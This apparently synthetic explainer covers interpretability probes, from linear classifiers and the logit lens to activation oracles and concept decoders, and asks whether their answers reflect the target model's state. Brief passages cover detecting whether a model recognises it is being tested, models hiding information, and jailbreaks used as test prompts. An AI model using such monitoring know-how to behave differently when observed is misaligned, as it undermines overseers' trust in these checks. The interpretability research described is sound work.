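# Probe capacity and selectivity when the probe is a generative language model

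## Activations, probes and language models used as probes

A probe is a model that predicts a property from the internal state of another model. Researchers use probes to find out what a neural network represents about its input, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a film review is favourable. For years the usual probe was a small classifier with a fixed list of possible answers. Since 2024 several research groups have instead used a language model, often one with billions of parameters. It takes the internal state and a question in plain English, and writes a reply.

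When a language model is used as a probe, a correct reply can come from the network under study or from the probe's own abilities. A probe's capacity is what it can do by itself. Selectivity, a measure introduced in 2019, compares a probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on a task it can solve only through its own learning. Both concepts were developed when probes were small classifiers, and researchers are still studying how far they apply to a probe that writes sentences.

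### Layers, tokens and activations

A language model predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, from the tokens before it. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one such as "photoperiodism" may take several. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that then transforms the vector at each position separately.

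Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ for the vectors once attention has made its contribution. The running total has a name of its own, the residual stream. An activation, in the sense that matters here, is the vector at one layer and one token position. In GPT-3, a large model from 2020, it consists of 12,288 numbers, and a prompt of a hundred tokens produces a hundred such vectors at every layer.

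An activation usually holds more than the identity of its word. "Book" enters the model as the same vector in "she will book a table" and in "he sold the book", but after a few layers attention has mixed in information from the neighbouring words and the two vectors differ. Researchers can't tell from the raw numbers what the difference means, so they use a probe. The model they inspect is the target model, which some papers call the subject model or the donor model.

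### A classifier as a probe

Part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a singular noun, an adjective and so on, is the standard example of a probing task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) ran sentences through ELMo, a pretrained language model, and trained a classifier to predict which of 45 tags each word had from ELMo's activation at that word. They kept ELMo's weights fixed while training the classifier because they wanted to measure ELMo as it was.

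The simplest such classifier is linear:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b).$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $A$ is a table of weights with one row per tag. Multiplying the two gives 45 scores, adding $b$ shifts each score by a constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The probe predicts the tag with the highest probability. On sentences outside the training set, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly.

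A probe's score depends on the form of the information in a layer as well as the amount. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) pointed out that a later layer computes its output from an earlier one, so it cannot contain information about the input that the earlier layer lacked. Yet on ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their linear probes fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The later layers had put the same information, or less of it, into a form that a simple classifier could use. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion beside a dump of hexadecimal code. The code holds more information, but only the photograph would warn a person in time to run.

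A linear probe tests whether a property is easy to extract, and a more powerful probe tests something different. Neither shows that the target model uses the property. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

### Putting an activation into a prompt

A generative probe is a pretrained language model that receives activations and answers in text. Papers also call it a verbalizer, a decoder or an oracle. The layers of a language model operate on vectors, so an activation can be inserted among them if it has the right number of entries. The easiest way to guarantee that the sizes match is to start the probe as a copy of the target model.

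Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe the procedure with a film review. The target model processes the review, and the experimenter records the activations at three token positions in layer 18. The probe then gets a prompt of its own: the words "Layer 18:", three placeholder tokens, and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" The placeholders are ordinary question marks that hold three positions open. After the probe's second layer, the software adds one recorded vector $v_i$ to the vector $h_i$ at each placeholder:

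$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The fraction keeps the direction of the recorded vector and discards its length. Multiplying by $\lVert h_i \rVert$ gives the result the length of the vector already in place, so activations from any layer have the same scale. The probe then runs as usual, with attention carrying information from the placeholders to later positions, and generates its answer token by token.

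An older variant overwrites the placeholder's vector. Karvonen and colleagues stopped using it because, when they trained with it, the vectors at the placeholder positions had grown by a factor of up to 100,000 before the injection.

The number of injected vectors also varies, and this difference matters more. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a comparison of five methods, gives each probe a single activation from the last token of a text. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) injects one vector for every token of the target's input, which gives the probe far more information for reconstructing the original text. A probe given activations from the full text can solve many classification tasks by recovering the text and reading the answer from it, so Karvonen and colleagues gave extra weight to single-vector examples in part of their training data.

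An ordinary language model is not trained to read activations inserted into its prompt, so most recent generative probes are fine-tuned, meaning that a pretrained model is trained further on examples of a particular task. Here the examples are activations paired with questions and correct answers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the resources fine-tuning needs by freezing the pretrained weights and training only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ to give $W_0 + BA$. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, calculated that for GPT-3 the trained parameters can amount to as little as 0.01% of the model. When the probe is a copy of the target, one set of frozen weights can serve as both. Karvonen and colleagues switched the adapter $BA$ off to collect activations from the target and on to train the probe.

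### Counting a prediction in bits

Accuracy measures only whether the top answer was right, so a probe that gives the correct tag a probability of 0.51 scores the same as one that gives it 0.99. Log-probability distinguishes the two. If a model assigns probability $p$ to the correct answer, its loss on that prediction is $-\log_2 p$ bits.

The unit comes from data compression. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine a sender who has both the activations and the tags, and who must send the tags to a receiver who has only the activations. Without a probe, sending one tag out of 45 takes $\log_2 45$, or about 5.5 bits. If the two share a probe that gives the correct tag a probability of 0.9, sending it takes about 0.15 bits. At a probability of 0.5 it takes one bit, and at 0.01 it takes about 6.6 bits, which is more than without a probe.

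The same arithmetic applies to an answer written in sentences. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so the numbers of bits add up. Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 take 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that arithmetic coding turns a model's predictions into an actual code, which is at most one bit longer than this sum for the entire sequence. Training a language model to predict text is therefore the same task as training it to compress text.

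Measures of compression differ in whether they count the bits needed to describe the model. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a benchmark that scores language models as text compressors, leaves them out. Voita and Titov include the probe in the code length because the receiver does not have the trained probe and must get it somehow. Either convention is workable for a small classifier, but the two can lead to very different conclusions about a probe with billions of parameters.

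### Memorisation, and what a language model adds to it

The original worry about powerful probes was memorization. If the activation at each word still reveals which word it is, a probe with enough capacity can learn from its training data that "the" is a determiner, "dog" is a noun, and so on. Most words take the same tag most of the time, so the probe will also do well on new sentences, whether or not the target model distinguishes nouns from verbs.

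Hewitt and Liang tested how much a probe could store in this way. In what they called a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same at every occurrence. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, because they did not exist when it was trained. An MLP probe with one hidden layer still got 92.8% of them right, compared with 97.3% for the real parts of speech. The probe could therefore have relied on a list to predict the real tags too, though the result does not prove that it did, so 97.3% on its own is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang preferred to think of probes as craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, compares the model to a camera, which nobody thinks has learned to recognise objects just because a neural network can classify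 its photographs.

An MLP probe begins with random weights, so it learns everything about parts of speech from the labelled examples and the activations. An experimenter can limit what it learns by using fewer examples or a smaller hidden layer. A pretrained language model can already classify "dog" as a noun before it is trained as a probe, so if an activation reveals the word, the probe can supply the tag itself. A small LoRA adapter limits what fine-tuning adds, but not the abilities already in the frozen weights. If the probe is a copy of the target model, both also start with the same knowledge, so it is hard to tell whether a true answer came from the target's activation or the probe's own weights.

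Such a probe can also draw conclusions that the target model never drew. Anthropic gives an example in its post on activation oracles, the type of generative probe that Karvonen and colleagues trained. A target model might register several details about a user without ever combining them to predict that the user is Irish. A probe trained to guess demographics could find those details in the activations and make the inference itself. Its answer would be correct about the user but wrong about what the target had concluded. Anthropic adds that in the worst case the probe might confabulate, or make up plausible guesses. Karvonen and colleagues found that their probes made frequent mistakes. The probes had not been trained to express uncertainty and often gave an answer even when confidence was low.

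The weakest probe is not necessarily the best one, because some properties may sit in activations in a form that no linear classifier can extract. Hewitt and Liang found signs of this when they trained probes to predict which word in a sentence depends grammatically on which. MLP probes could outperform simpler ones even after tuning to limit memorisation. A classifier also needs new labelled examples for each new property, whereas a generative probe needs only a new question. This is a considerable advantage for anyone searching a model for something they did not think to label in advance, but it comes from the same capacity that makes the probe's answers hard to trust.

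### From classifiers to generative probes

In 2015 Arne Köhn and others used linear classifiers to extract grammatical properties from word vectors. In 2016 Alain and Bengio, and independently two groups in language processing, applied the method to the intermediate layers of deep networks. By 2018 researchers were probing for a wide range of linguistic properties, and MLPs were at least as popular as linear classifiers. Criticism of these probes followed, with control tasks in 2019 and Voita and Titov's measure of description length in bits in 2020. Also in 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist published the logit lens, which feeds an intermediate activation directly into the target model's output layer to see which tokens score highest.

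Two methods from early 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, insert activations into the prompt of a language model that has not been specially trained to interpret them. LatentQA, which Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced in December 2024, added fine-tuning on questions and answers about activations. A year later, Karvonen and colleagues broadened the training to about a million examples of several kinds. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a generative probe without labelled answers, together with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the probe's text.

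## Four ways a generative probe can reach a correct answer

When a probe answers correctly, researchers who use probes conclude that the activation encodes the answer. That conclusion follows only if the probe has no other way to produce the answer.

A capable probe can reach a correct answer in other ways. Hewitt and Liang noted that if an activation preserves its input without loss, an expressive enough classifier with enough training data can learn any task from it. Language models nearly meet this condition. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts to a standard transformer produce different final activations at the last token, except in cases with probability zero. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts with the same activation. In principle, then, a single vector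 can determine the whole text before it, and therefore everything that could be worked out from that text.

The word "encodes" therefore has two meanings in the argument. If it means that some procedure could derive the answer from the activation, the conclusion is true of almost any question about the text and reveals little about the target model. If it means that the target has computed the answer, the conclusion is useful, but the second premise is false because the probe may have done the computing. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, a paper from November 2026, still lists as contested whether such descriptions reflect the target's internals or the describing model's own knowledge.

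### One question, four routes

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a person called Alice, whose country of origin the probe has to name. Suppose the target model reads "Born in Nantes, Alice Milliat" and the experimenter records the activation at the last token of the surname. These models attend only backwards, so the vector can carry information about Nantes but not about anything later in the sentence. The probe receives the vector and the question "Which country is this person from?" It correctly answers "France", since Milliat was a French campaigner for women's sport.

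The target may already have retrieved her nationality, in which case the probe only has to put it into words. This is reading, and there is good evidence that activations at names contain facts about their subjects. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of a subject's name and tested them on subjects not used in training. For facts about people, the probes reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.69 at the best layer (a score of 1 would mean the right answer always came first). *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) describes the process as enrichment, in which early and middle layers can add attributes to a subject's representation before any of them is requested.

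If the text had said "Born in Nantes, France", the probe could have recovered the word "France" and repeated it. With the original text, it could recover "Nantes" and use its own knowledge of geography to infer the country. Both are cases of text inversion, the recovery of the target's input from its activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) names text inversion as a reason why activation oracles are hard to evaluate.

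Exact recovery is harder than it may seem from the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers a text one token at a time, trying candidates until the resulting activation matches, and it needs the activation at every position. But here the probe needs to recover only one word of the text.

Finally, the probe may recognise the name and recall Milliat's nationality from its own weights, without using Nantes. The question can also suggest the answer, so a probe asked "Is this person French?" can answer yes without even identifying the name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make a similar point in favour of natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation without being asked anything specific. An autoencoder's unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence that the target represented the user as Russian than a yes from a probe that was asked whether it did.

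| Route | What the activation supplies | What the probe adds | Answer if the target wrongly treats Milliat as Belgian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The target's conclusion | Words for it | Belgium |
| Repetition | "France", if the text contains it | Nothing more | France |
| Inference | "Nantes" | Nantes is in France | France |
| Recall | At most the name | Milliat is French | France |

When the target is right about Milliat, all four routes lead to the same answer, so accuracy scores cannot distinguish them. The routes can lead to different answers when the target is wrong or has learned something the probe has not. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues created such mismatches by training targets on invented biographies, and the probes often answered from their own knowledge. A single answer may also combine routes, for instance when weak information about France in the activation makes the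 probe more likely to give a nationality that its own weights already weakly favour.

### Questions about the world and questions about the target

A question can reveal the target's state only if its correct answer depends on that state. "Which country does the target take Milliat to be from?" meets this condition, as do questions about what the target plans to write or will output next. "Which country is Milliat from?" does not, because its correct answer can be found in an encyclopedia and would be the same if the target had never existed.

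Some of these answers are available without a probe. An experimenter can usually learn what the target will output by running it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues therefore reserve the term "privileged information" for information that can be obtained from internal states but not through black-box access, such as prompting. A belief that the target holds but does not disclose would qualify.

But asking about the target does not force the probe to read the activation. Models mostly accept what their input states, so a probe could do well by reporting what any reader of the text would believe. The blog post *current activation oracles are hard to use* reports a stricter test, which keeps the words the same and changes the state behind them. The target worked on maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary measurement, and the experimenters collected neutral phrases that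 could occur in either case, such as "No, because it's a". They gave an activation oracle the activations from identical phrases in both conditions. The oracle's classification was the same in both conditions for 53 of the 54 phrases.

An experiment can establish the correct answer to some questions about the target. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues ran a target on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded the effect on the output. They trained a second model to predict whether the output would change, and to what. The correct answer is a fact about the target's mechanism, but a capable model could still guess many such outcomes from general knowledge.

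Beliefs are harder to check because researchers cannot observe them directly. To find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the prompts more realistic or steered the model's activations, and found that the descriptions generally shifted as expected. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have shifted in the same way. The experiments are good evidence that the descriptions track something in the target that differs between tests and ordinary use, but weaker evidence that it is a belief about being tested.

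Asking the target directly afterwards does not settle the matter either because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, a follow-up question lets the model combine cues from the whole conversation that it may not have combined while writing its reply. They speculate that a probe given a single activation is less able to do this, since it has less to infer from.

### Encoded, easy to extract, and used

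A correct answer about a property of the activation doesn't show how the property is stored or whether the target uses it. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) examined this problem for syntax trees, which record how the words of a sentence depend on one another. They estimated that an English sentence contains an average of 31.2 bits of information about its tree. A probe with exactly the form of one attention head could extract up to 28.0 of those bits from the activations of BERT, an earlier language model. Yet they found that none of BERT's own trained heads computed weights that strongly resembled syntax trees.

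So a component of the model could extract nearly all the information, but the experiment did not show that the model used it. Several heads might have shared the work, as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge. According to the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, a system represents information only if it uses that information to perform its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to tying the definition to particular tasks, because this makes claims about what a model represents less general.

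The usual way to test whether a model uses a feature is to intervene on it. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature associated with Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed it and substituted a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had not contributed to the original answer, the swap should have had no such effect.

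In the Milliat example, "France" is encoded if any procedure, however laborious, can recover it from the activation. It is easy to extract if, for example, a linear probe can find it. It is used if replacing it with "Belgium" changes what the target goes on to write, such as the capital of her country. A generative probe's correct answer doesn't by itself establish any of these, because the probe may have recalled it. A probe can also fail to report information that the activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words.

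### When the probe is a copy of the target

The post on activation oracles gives an example of how hard it can be to tell reading from recall when the oracle is a copy of its target. Qwen3, a Chinese model, withholds facts about politically sensitive subjects, and an oracle fine-tuned from it might say that the target is hiding information about organ harvesting. The oracle could have found this in the activations or known about the subject from the training it shares with the target.

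If a copy of the target has stored Milliat's nationality, the target very probably has too. The copy's recall is therefore evidence about what the target's weights store, but the experimenter inspected an activation to learn whether the target had retrieved the fact while processing this particular text.

There is also a case for using a copy of the target model as the probe. A model used to interpret itself may reach internal variables that outside analysis of its behaviour cannot reliably recover, which Barez and colleagues call the privileged access hypothesis. Li, Guo and colleagues tested a version of it by training several models to describe the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each description by how well it predicted where in a text the described direction would be active. On ordinary activations, a copy of the target scored 49.7 out of 100. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored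 33.8, even after extra training to map the target's activations into its own. If the descriptions had come mainly from recall or general reasoning, the larger model should have done at least as well.

The advantage does not seem to require the probe and target to be the same model, though. Llama-3-8B, the target's predecessor, scored 49.3, so the advantage may come from having similar activations. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding that models predict their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predict other models'. The comparison by Li, Guo and colleagues supports using closely related models as probes, but it does not show that any particular answer from a copy came from reading the activations.

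### When the target gets there only in later layers

The recorded activation may come from a middle layer when the target would compute the answer only in later layers. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The models typically identified the performer, John Lennon, in early layers and the spouse, Yoko Ono, in later ones. They sometimes failed on the combined question even when they could answer each step separately.

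Biran and colleagues suspected that these models had resolved the first step too late, leaving few layers for the second. They took an activation from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer of the same model, and let the model continue from there. With the best choice of layers, this produced the right answer in up to 66% of the cases the model had originally gotten wrong.

Injecting an activation into a generative probe has a similar effect. A vector from the middle layers of the target enters near the bottom of the probe and passes through most of the probe's layers. The probe might therefore answer "Yoko Ono" when the target had only reached Lennon and might never have gone further. This answer doesn't fit neatly into any of the four routes, because the probe would have read the target's intermediate result and inferred the second step from that rather than from recovered text.

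Whether such an answer is a mistake depends on the question. It is correct as a prediction of the target's output if the target goes on to produce "Yoko Ono", but it is false either way as a report of what the target has computed at that layer.

It is hard to tell at which layer a model reaches a conclusion. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that the final answer can become decodable before the results of the intermediate steps. On four-step questions, the answer first appeared in Llama 3 8B at layer 4.2 on average, at the last token of the question, while the result of the first step appeared at layer 5.6, at the name the question starts from. So a probe that gives an answer early has not necessarily inferred it. But Liu and colleagues, like Biran and colleagues, decoded these entities with Patchscopes, which is itself a generative probe and may have inferred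 some of the early answers itself. Liu and colleagues also corrupted activations directly, and the results suggest that early information does influence the answer.

### Whether reading differs from computing

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure or has just learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, called this a "false dichotomy". If probing means estimating how much information an activation carries about a property, a probe can succeed only to the extent that the information is there. A weak probe underestimates the amount, so they recommend using the best-performing probe available, however complex.

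They accept that, under their definition, activations contain no more information about a linguistic property than the original sentence does, which follows from the data processing inequality. They argue that this casts doubt on probing as a scientific enterprise and shows that researchers need a more formal definition of "ease of extraction".

They correctly object that every probe does more than read. A linear classifier does some arithmetic, a two-layer classifier does somewhat more, and a language model that turns "Nantes" into "France" does more still. No particular amount of computation separates reading from inference.

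The argument applies less well to recall. Pimentel and colleagues had in mind probes that learn a task from activations and labels. A pretrained language model also has facts from its pretraining, so it can answer correctly when the activation contributes nothing. And although the difference is one of degree, not every question about the target is. If the target comes to treat Milliat as Belgian while its input stays the same, a probe that reports the target's state should change its answer, however much computation that takes.

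## Probe capacity, from the logit lens to fine-tuned language models

For a small classifier, the number of parameters is a fair measure of capacity. A linear probe that makes a binary classification from a vector of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 parameters, and the probing experiment trains all of them. For a probe built from a language model, the parameter count combines three kinds of capacity that can vary independently.

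Trained parameters are the ones an experimenter adjusts on examples of the probing task, such as those in a LoRA adapter. They limit how much the probe can memorise from those examples. Pretrained knowledge is what the weights contained before probing began, such as English grammar or the location of Nantes. Run-time computation is the processing the probe does from the point where the activation enters until the answer is complete. It grows with the number of layers the activation has left to pass through and with the length of the answer, because the probe runs its layers again for each token.

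A copy of an eight-billion-parameter model, used as a probe without further training, has no trained parameters in this sense but a great deal of pretrained knowledge, whereas a matrix fitted to one layer of the same model can have 17 million trained parameters and no pretrained knowledge. Spare trained parameters let a probe memorise labels, while pretrained knowledge lets it recall a fact that the activation lacks. Extra run-time computation lets it compute a conclusion that the target had not computed.

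### Lenses that produce single tokens

The logit lens has very little of any of the three. A language model ends with an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the final layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell.$$

The logit lens requires no training. It skips every layer after layer $\ell$ and ranks the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model processing the sequence A B C A B. The token C might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and rank first by the last layer.

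The unembedding matrix fits the format of the final layer, however, and an earlier layer may hold the same information in a different arrangement. A meaningless list from the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) for each layer:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

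Training adjusts $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the divergence between the lens's predicted probabilities and the model's output probabilities. For 4,096-dimensional activations, each layer's map has about 17 million parameters.

Even this much capacity can let a probe output an answer that its target has not yet computed. Training rewards the tuned lens for predicting the model's final output from a middle layer, whether or not the model has reached that output by then. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. For the prompt about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it could in principle learn that activations resembling those for Lennon tend to precede "Yoko". It would then output "Yoko" at a layer where the model had only identified Lennon, hiding that intermediate step.

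Both lenses also output only single tokens. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that a lens can show only "black" when the activation carries information about a black hole. It would show the same token for "black coffee". To get a phrase or a sentence, the experimenter needs a probe that can generate language.

### Injection without training

Patchscopes obtains the sentence from an ordinary language model. The experimenter writes an elicitation prompt, runs the model on it, and overwrites the vector at one position with the activation under study. One such prompt is "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". The pattern leads the model to repeat whatever is at the question mark, so its next tokens should name what the injected vector represents. SelfIE, published at about the same time, works much the same way. In the versions that *Universal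 Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tested, Patchscopes fills one placeholder with the activation and SelfIE fills five with copies of it.

Since neither method trains anything, all of their capacity comes from pretrained knowledge and run-time computation. The prompt determines how much of that capacity is used. Barez and colleagues illustrate Patchscopes with the vector for "United Kingdom", injected into a prompt that leads the model to name the largest city. The model can answer "London" even if the vector contains nothing about London, because it can supply the city from its own weights. The repetition prompt makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Gong and colleagues cite a finding that familiar word associations can override the information in the injected activation while the model generates its description.

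An injected vector is also unlike anything the model processed at that position in pretraining. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* compared several methods on questions about short texts, giving each method a single activation. It scored the answers with BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference. With Qwen3-4B as the target, Patchscopes and SelfIE scored about −0.19 and −0.20, while three trained methods scored between 0.23 and 0.34.

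The gap probably overstates how much better the trained methods are at reading activations. They were trained on hundreds of thousands of question-and-answer pairs in the style of the test, so they had learned what an answer should look like as well as how to use an activation. Karvonen and colleagues found that untrained models performed near chance on yes-or-no classification and thought the cause was probably sensitivity to prompt format.

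### Training a model to answer questions

LatentQA is the task of answering open questions about activations, and also the name of the line of work that trains language models to do it. The training method is called latent interpretation tuning. Each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. The researchers give the target a control prompt, such as "In your next reply, please try to evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris", and record activations while the target processes it. The question might be how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer would be that they highlight a sense of self-assured victory. A second language model writes the control prompts, questions and answers. The researchers then fine-tune the probe to produce the answer from the activation and the question.

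The answers in these examples give another language model's interpretation of the instruction. The procedure does not check whether the target internalized the instruction. A probe that recovers the words "triumphant hubris" and paraphrases them receives the maximum score, so the training rewards text inversion as much as reading the target's state.

Activation oracles keep this design and broaden the training. Karvonen and colleagues used a million examples, about 65 million tokens in all, from three tasks:

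- Questions about system prompts (64,000 examples) come from the original LatentQA data.
- Yes-or-no classification (336,000 examples) draws on seven existing datasets, with questions about sentiment, verb tense or whether a statement is true.
- Context prediction (600,000 examples) gives the oracle one or more activations from a passage and asks for the tokens just before or just after them. The paper's appendix puts the length at up to 50 tokens, its main text at up to 20.

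The activations come from layers a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the target and enter the oracle through the norm-matched addition described earlier. For the open-weight models, training changes only a LoRA adapter of rank 64, meaning that its two thin matrices are 64 wide. Training took 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor for Qwen3-8B and 90 H200-hours for Llama-3.3-70B. For the Claude Haiku 3.5 version, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned all of the oracle's parameters and replaced the vector at the placeholder instead of adding to it.

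Context prediction needs no labels, so researchers can generate as much training data as they like. But it also trains two of the abilities that make a generative probe's answers hard to interpret. Predicting the preceding tokens is text inversion, and predicting the following tokens trains the probe to combine what it extracts with its pretrained knowledge of how texts continue.

Context prediction improved the oracles. Karvonen and colleagues trained one version on 400,000 examples without context prediction and another on 400,000 examples, 60% of which were context prediction. The second version did better on most evaluations, although it had seen fewer labelled questions. Both versions had the same architecture and number of trained parameters, so one could not have predicted the difference from their parameter counts.

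### Narrowing what reaches the decoder

Limiting a language model's capacity directly is difficult, but an experimenter can limit what the model receives. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) places a bottleneck between the activation and the language model that answers questions about it. An encoder scores the activation at each token against 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, then keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. These 16 are then converted back into a vector and injected into the decoder, which is a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter. The encoder never receives the question, so it cannot choose concepts to suit a particular answer.

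The encoder and decoder learn together, without labels. The target reads 32 tokens of web text, the encoder compresses the activations of the last 16, and the decoder predicts the 16 tokens that follow. Huang and colleagues then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder on questions about what the target had assumed about a user. These data reflect the target's state more closely than LatentQA's do, because they include only conversations in which the target's answers to several questions consistently revealed the assumption.

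The bottleneck reduced performance little on this task, and after training on 36 million tokens or more, the system matched a LatentQA decoder that received whole activations. The reduction was larger on other tasks. Huang and colleagues used three kinds of jailbreak, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions, and asked the decoder what the target was thinking about. For the most complicated kind, removing the bottleneck more than tripled how often the decoder mentioned the harmful action. The 16 concepts evidently left out information that the activation contained.

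In return, the bottleneck provides a record of what the decoder had to work with. When the target refused harmful requests, about half of the decoder's answers gave concern about legal liability as the reason, although the target's own responses usually cited the user's safety. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the strongest concepts had a description that mentioned legal or formal contexts. This gives some support to the decoder's answer, but the same description also covers full stops and references to future events. The match would therefore be stronger evidence if the concept were rare on harmless prompts.

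Choosing 16 concepts out of 32,768 still takes about 196 bits, before counting the strength of each concept. Identifying one token in the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, the target in these experiments, takes at most 17 bits. In principle, the channel can therefore carry more than enough information for the decoder to recover the text.

The decoder also keeps all of its pretrained knowledge, which it can use to make inferences. In one example, the target's system message implied that the user was male, and Huang and colleagues list concepts for the names "Jeff" and "Luis" as the relevant ones. A decoder that answers "male" from those concepts has made a small inference from the names.

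Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens instead limits the influence of the language model's guesses. The model proposes candidate phrases, using the source text and the tokens that a lens ranks highest. The method then derives a vector for each candidate and ranks the candidates by how closely their vectors align with the original activation, regardless of the probability the model assigned to each phrase.

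Across five models, the better of two versions placed the correct phrase in the top ten for 54.5% of test items. When Gong and colleagues added the correct phrase to the list of candidates, the scoring step ranked it in the top ten at least 80% of the time, so most failures occurred because the correct phrase had not been proposed. To measure how much the model could guess, they gave it the source text and the correct first token but no activation, and it completed the phrase correctly in 89.9% of cases.

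| Method | Trained parameters | Pretrained knowledge | Run-time computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Target's unembedding matrix | That matrix only | Ranked tokens |
| Tuned lens | One affine map per layer | Target's unembedding matrix | The map and the matrix | Ranked tokens |
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | None | A whole language model | Layers above the injection point | Free text |
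| LatentQA | Fine-tuned weights | A whole language model | All layers after the first | Answer to a question |
| Activation oracle | LoRA adapter, or all weights for Claude | A whole language model | All layers after the second, in the LoRA versions | Answer to a question |
| Predictive Concept Decoder | Concept encoder and LoRA adapter | A whole language model | All or nearly all layers | Answer, with a list of concepts |

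### What a larger decoder adds

Most generative probes are copies of their targets, so their size is fixed. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* made it possible to vary the size by training an adapter that translates one model's activations into another's input format. The default adapter has 241 million parameters and turns a single activation into 64 vectors, which replace ordinary token embeddings in the decoder's input. The adapter first learns text inversion, which means making a frozen decoder reproduce the text that led to the activation. The adapter and decoder then both learn to answer questions about the text, with the decoder trained through LoRA.

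The study trained Qwen3 decoders of four sizes to read activations from layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B. Between the smallest decoder (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (14 billion), BERTScore rose from 0.323 to 0.388, word overlap with the reference answers rose from 0.250 to 0.309, and average loss fell by about 0.6 bits per token. The 8B decoder had a lower loss than the 4B one but practically the same BERTScore (0.368 against 0.369). Decoder size made little difference to classification but more to retrieving facts and summarising the text.

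*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varied both size and depth, and used a different kind of input. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a direction in activation space. SAEVerbalizer injects a feature's direction into a language model and trains the model to describe the feature. The injection works much as it does for activation oracles, with an added factor $\alpha$, normally 0.2, that sets its strength. Another language model judged whether each description agreed with a reference description inferred from texts that activate the feature.

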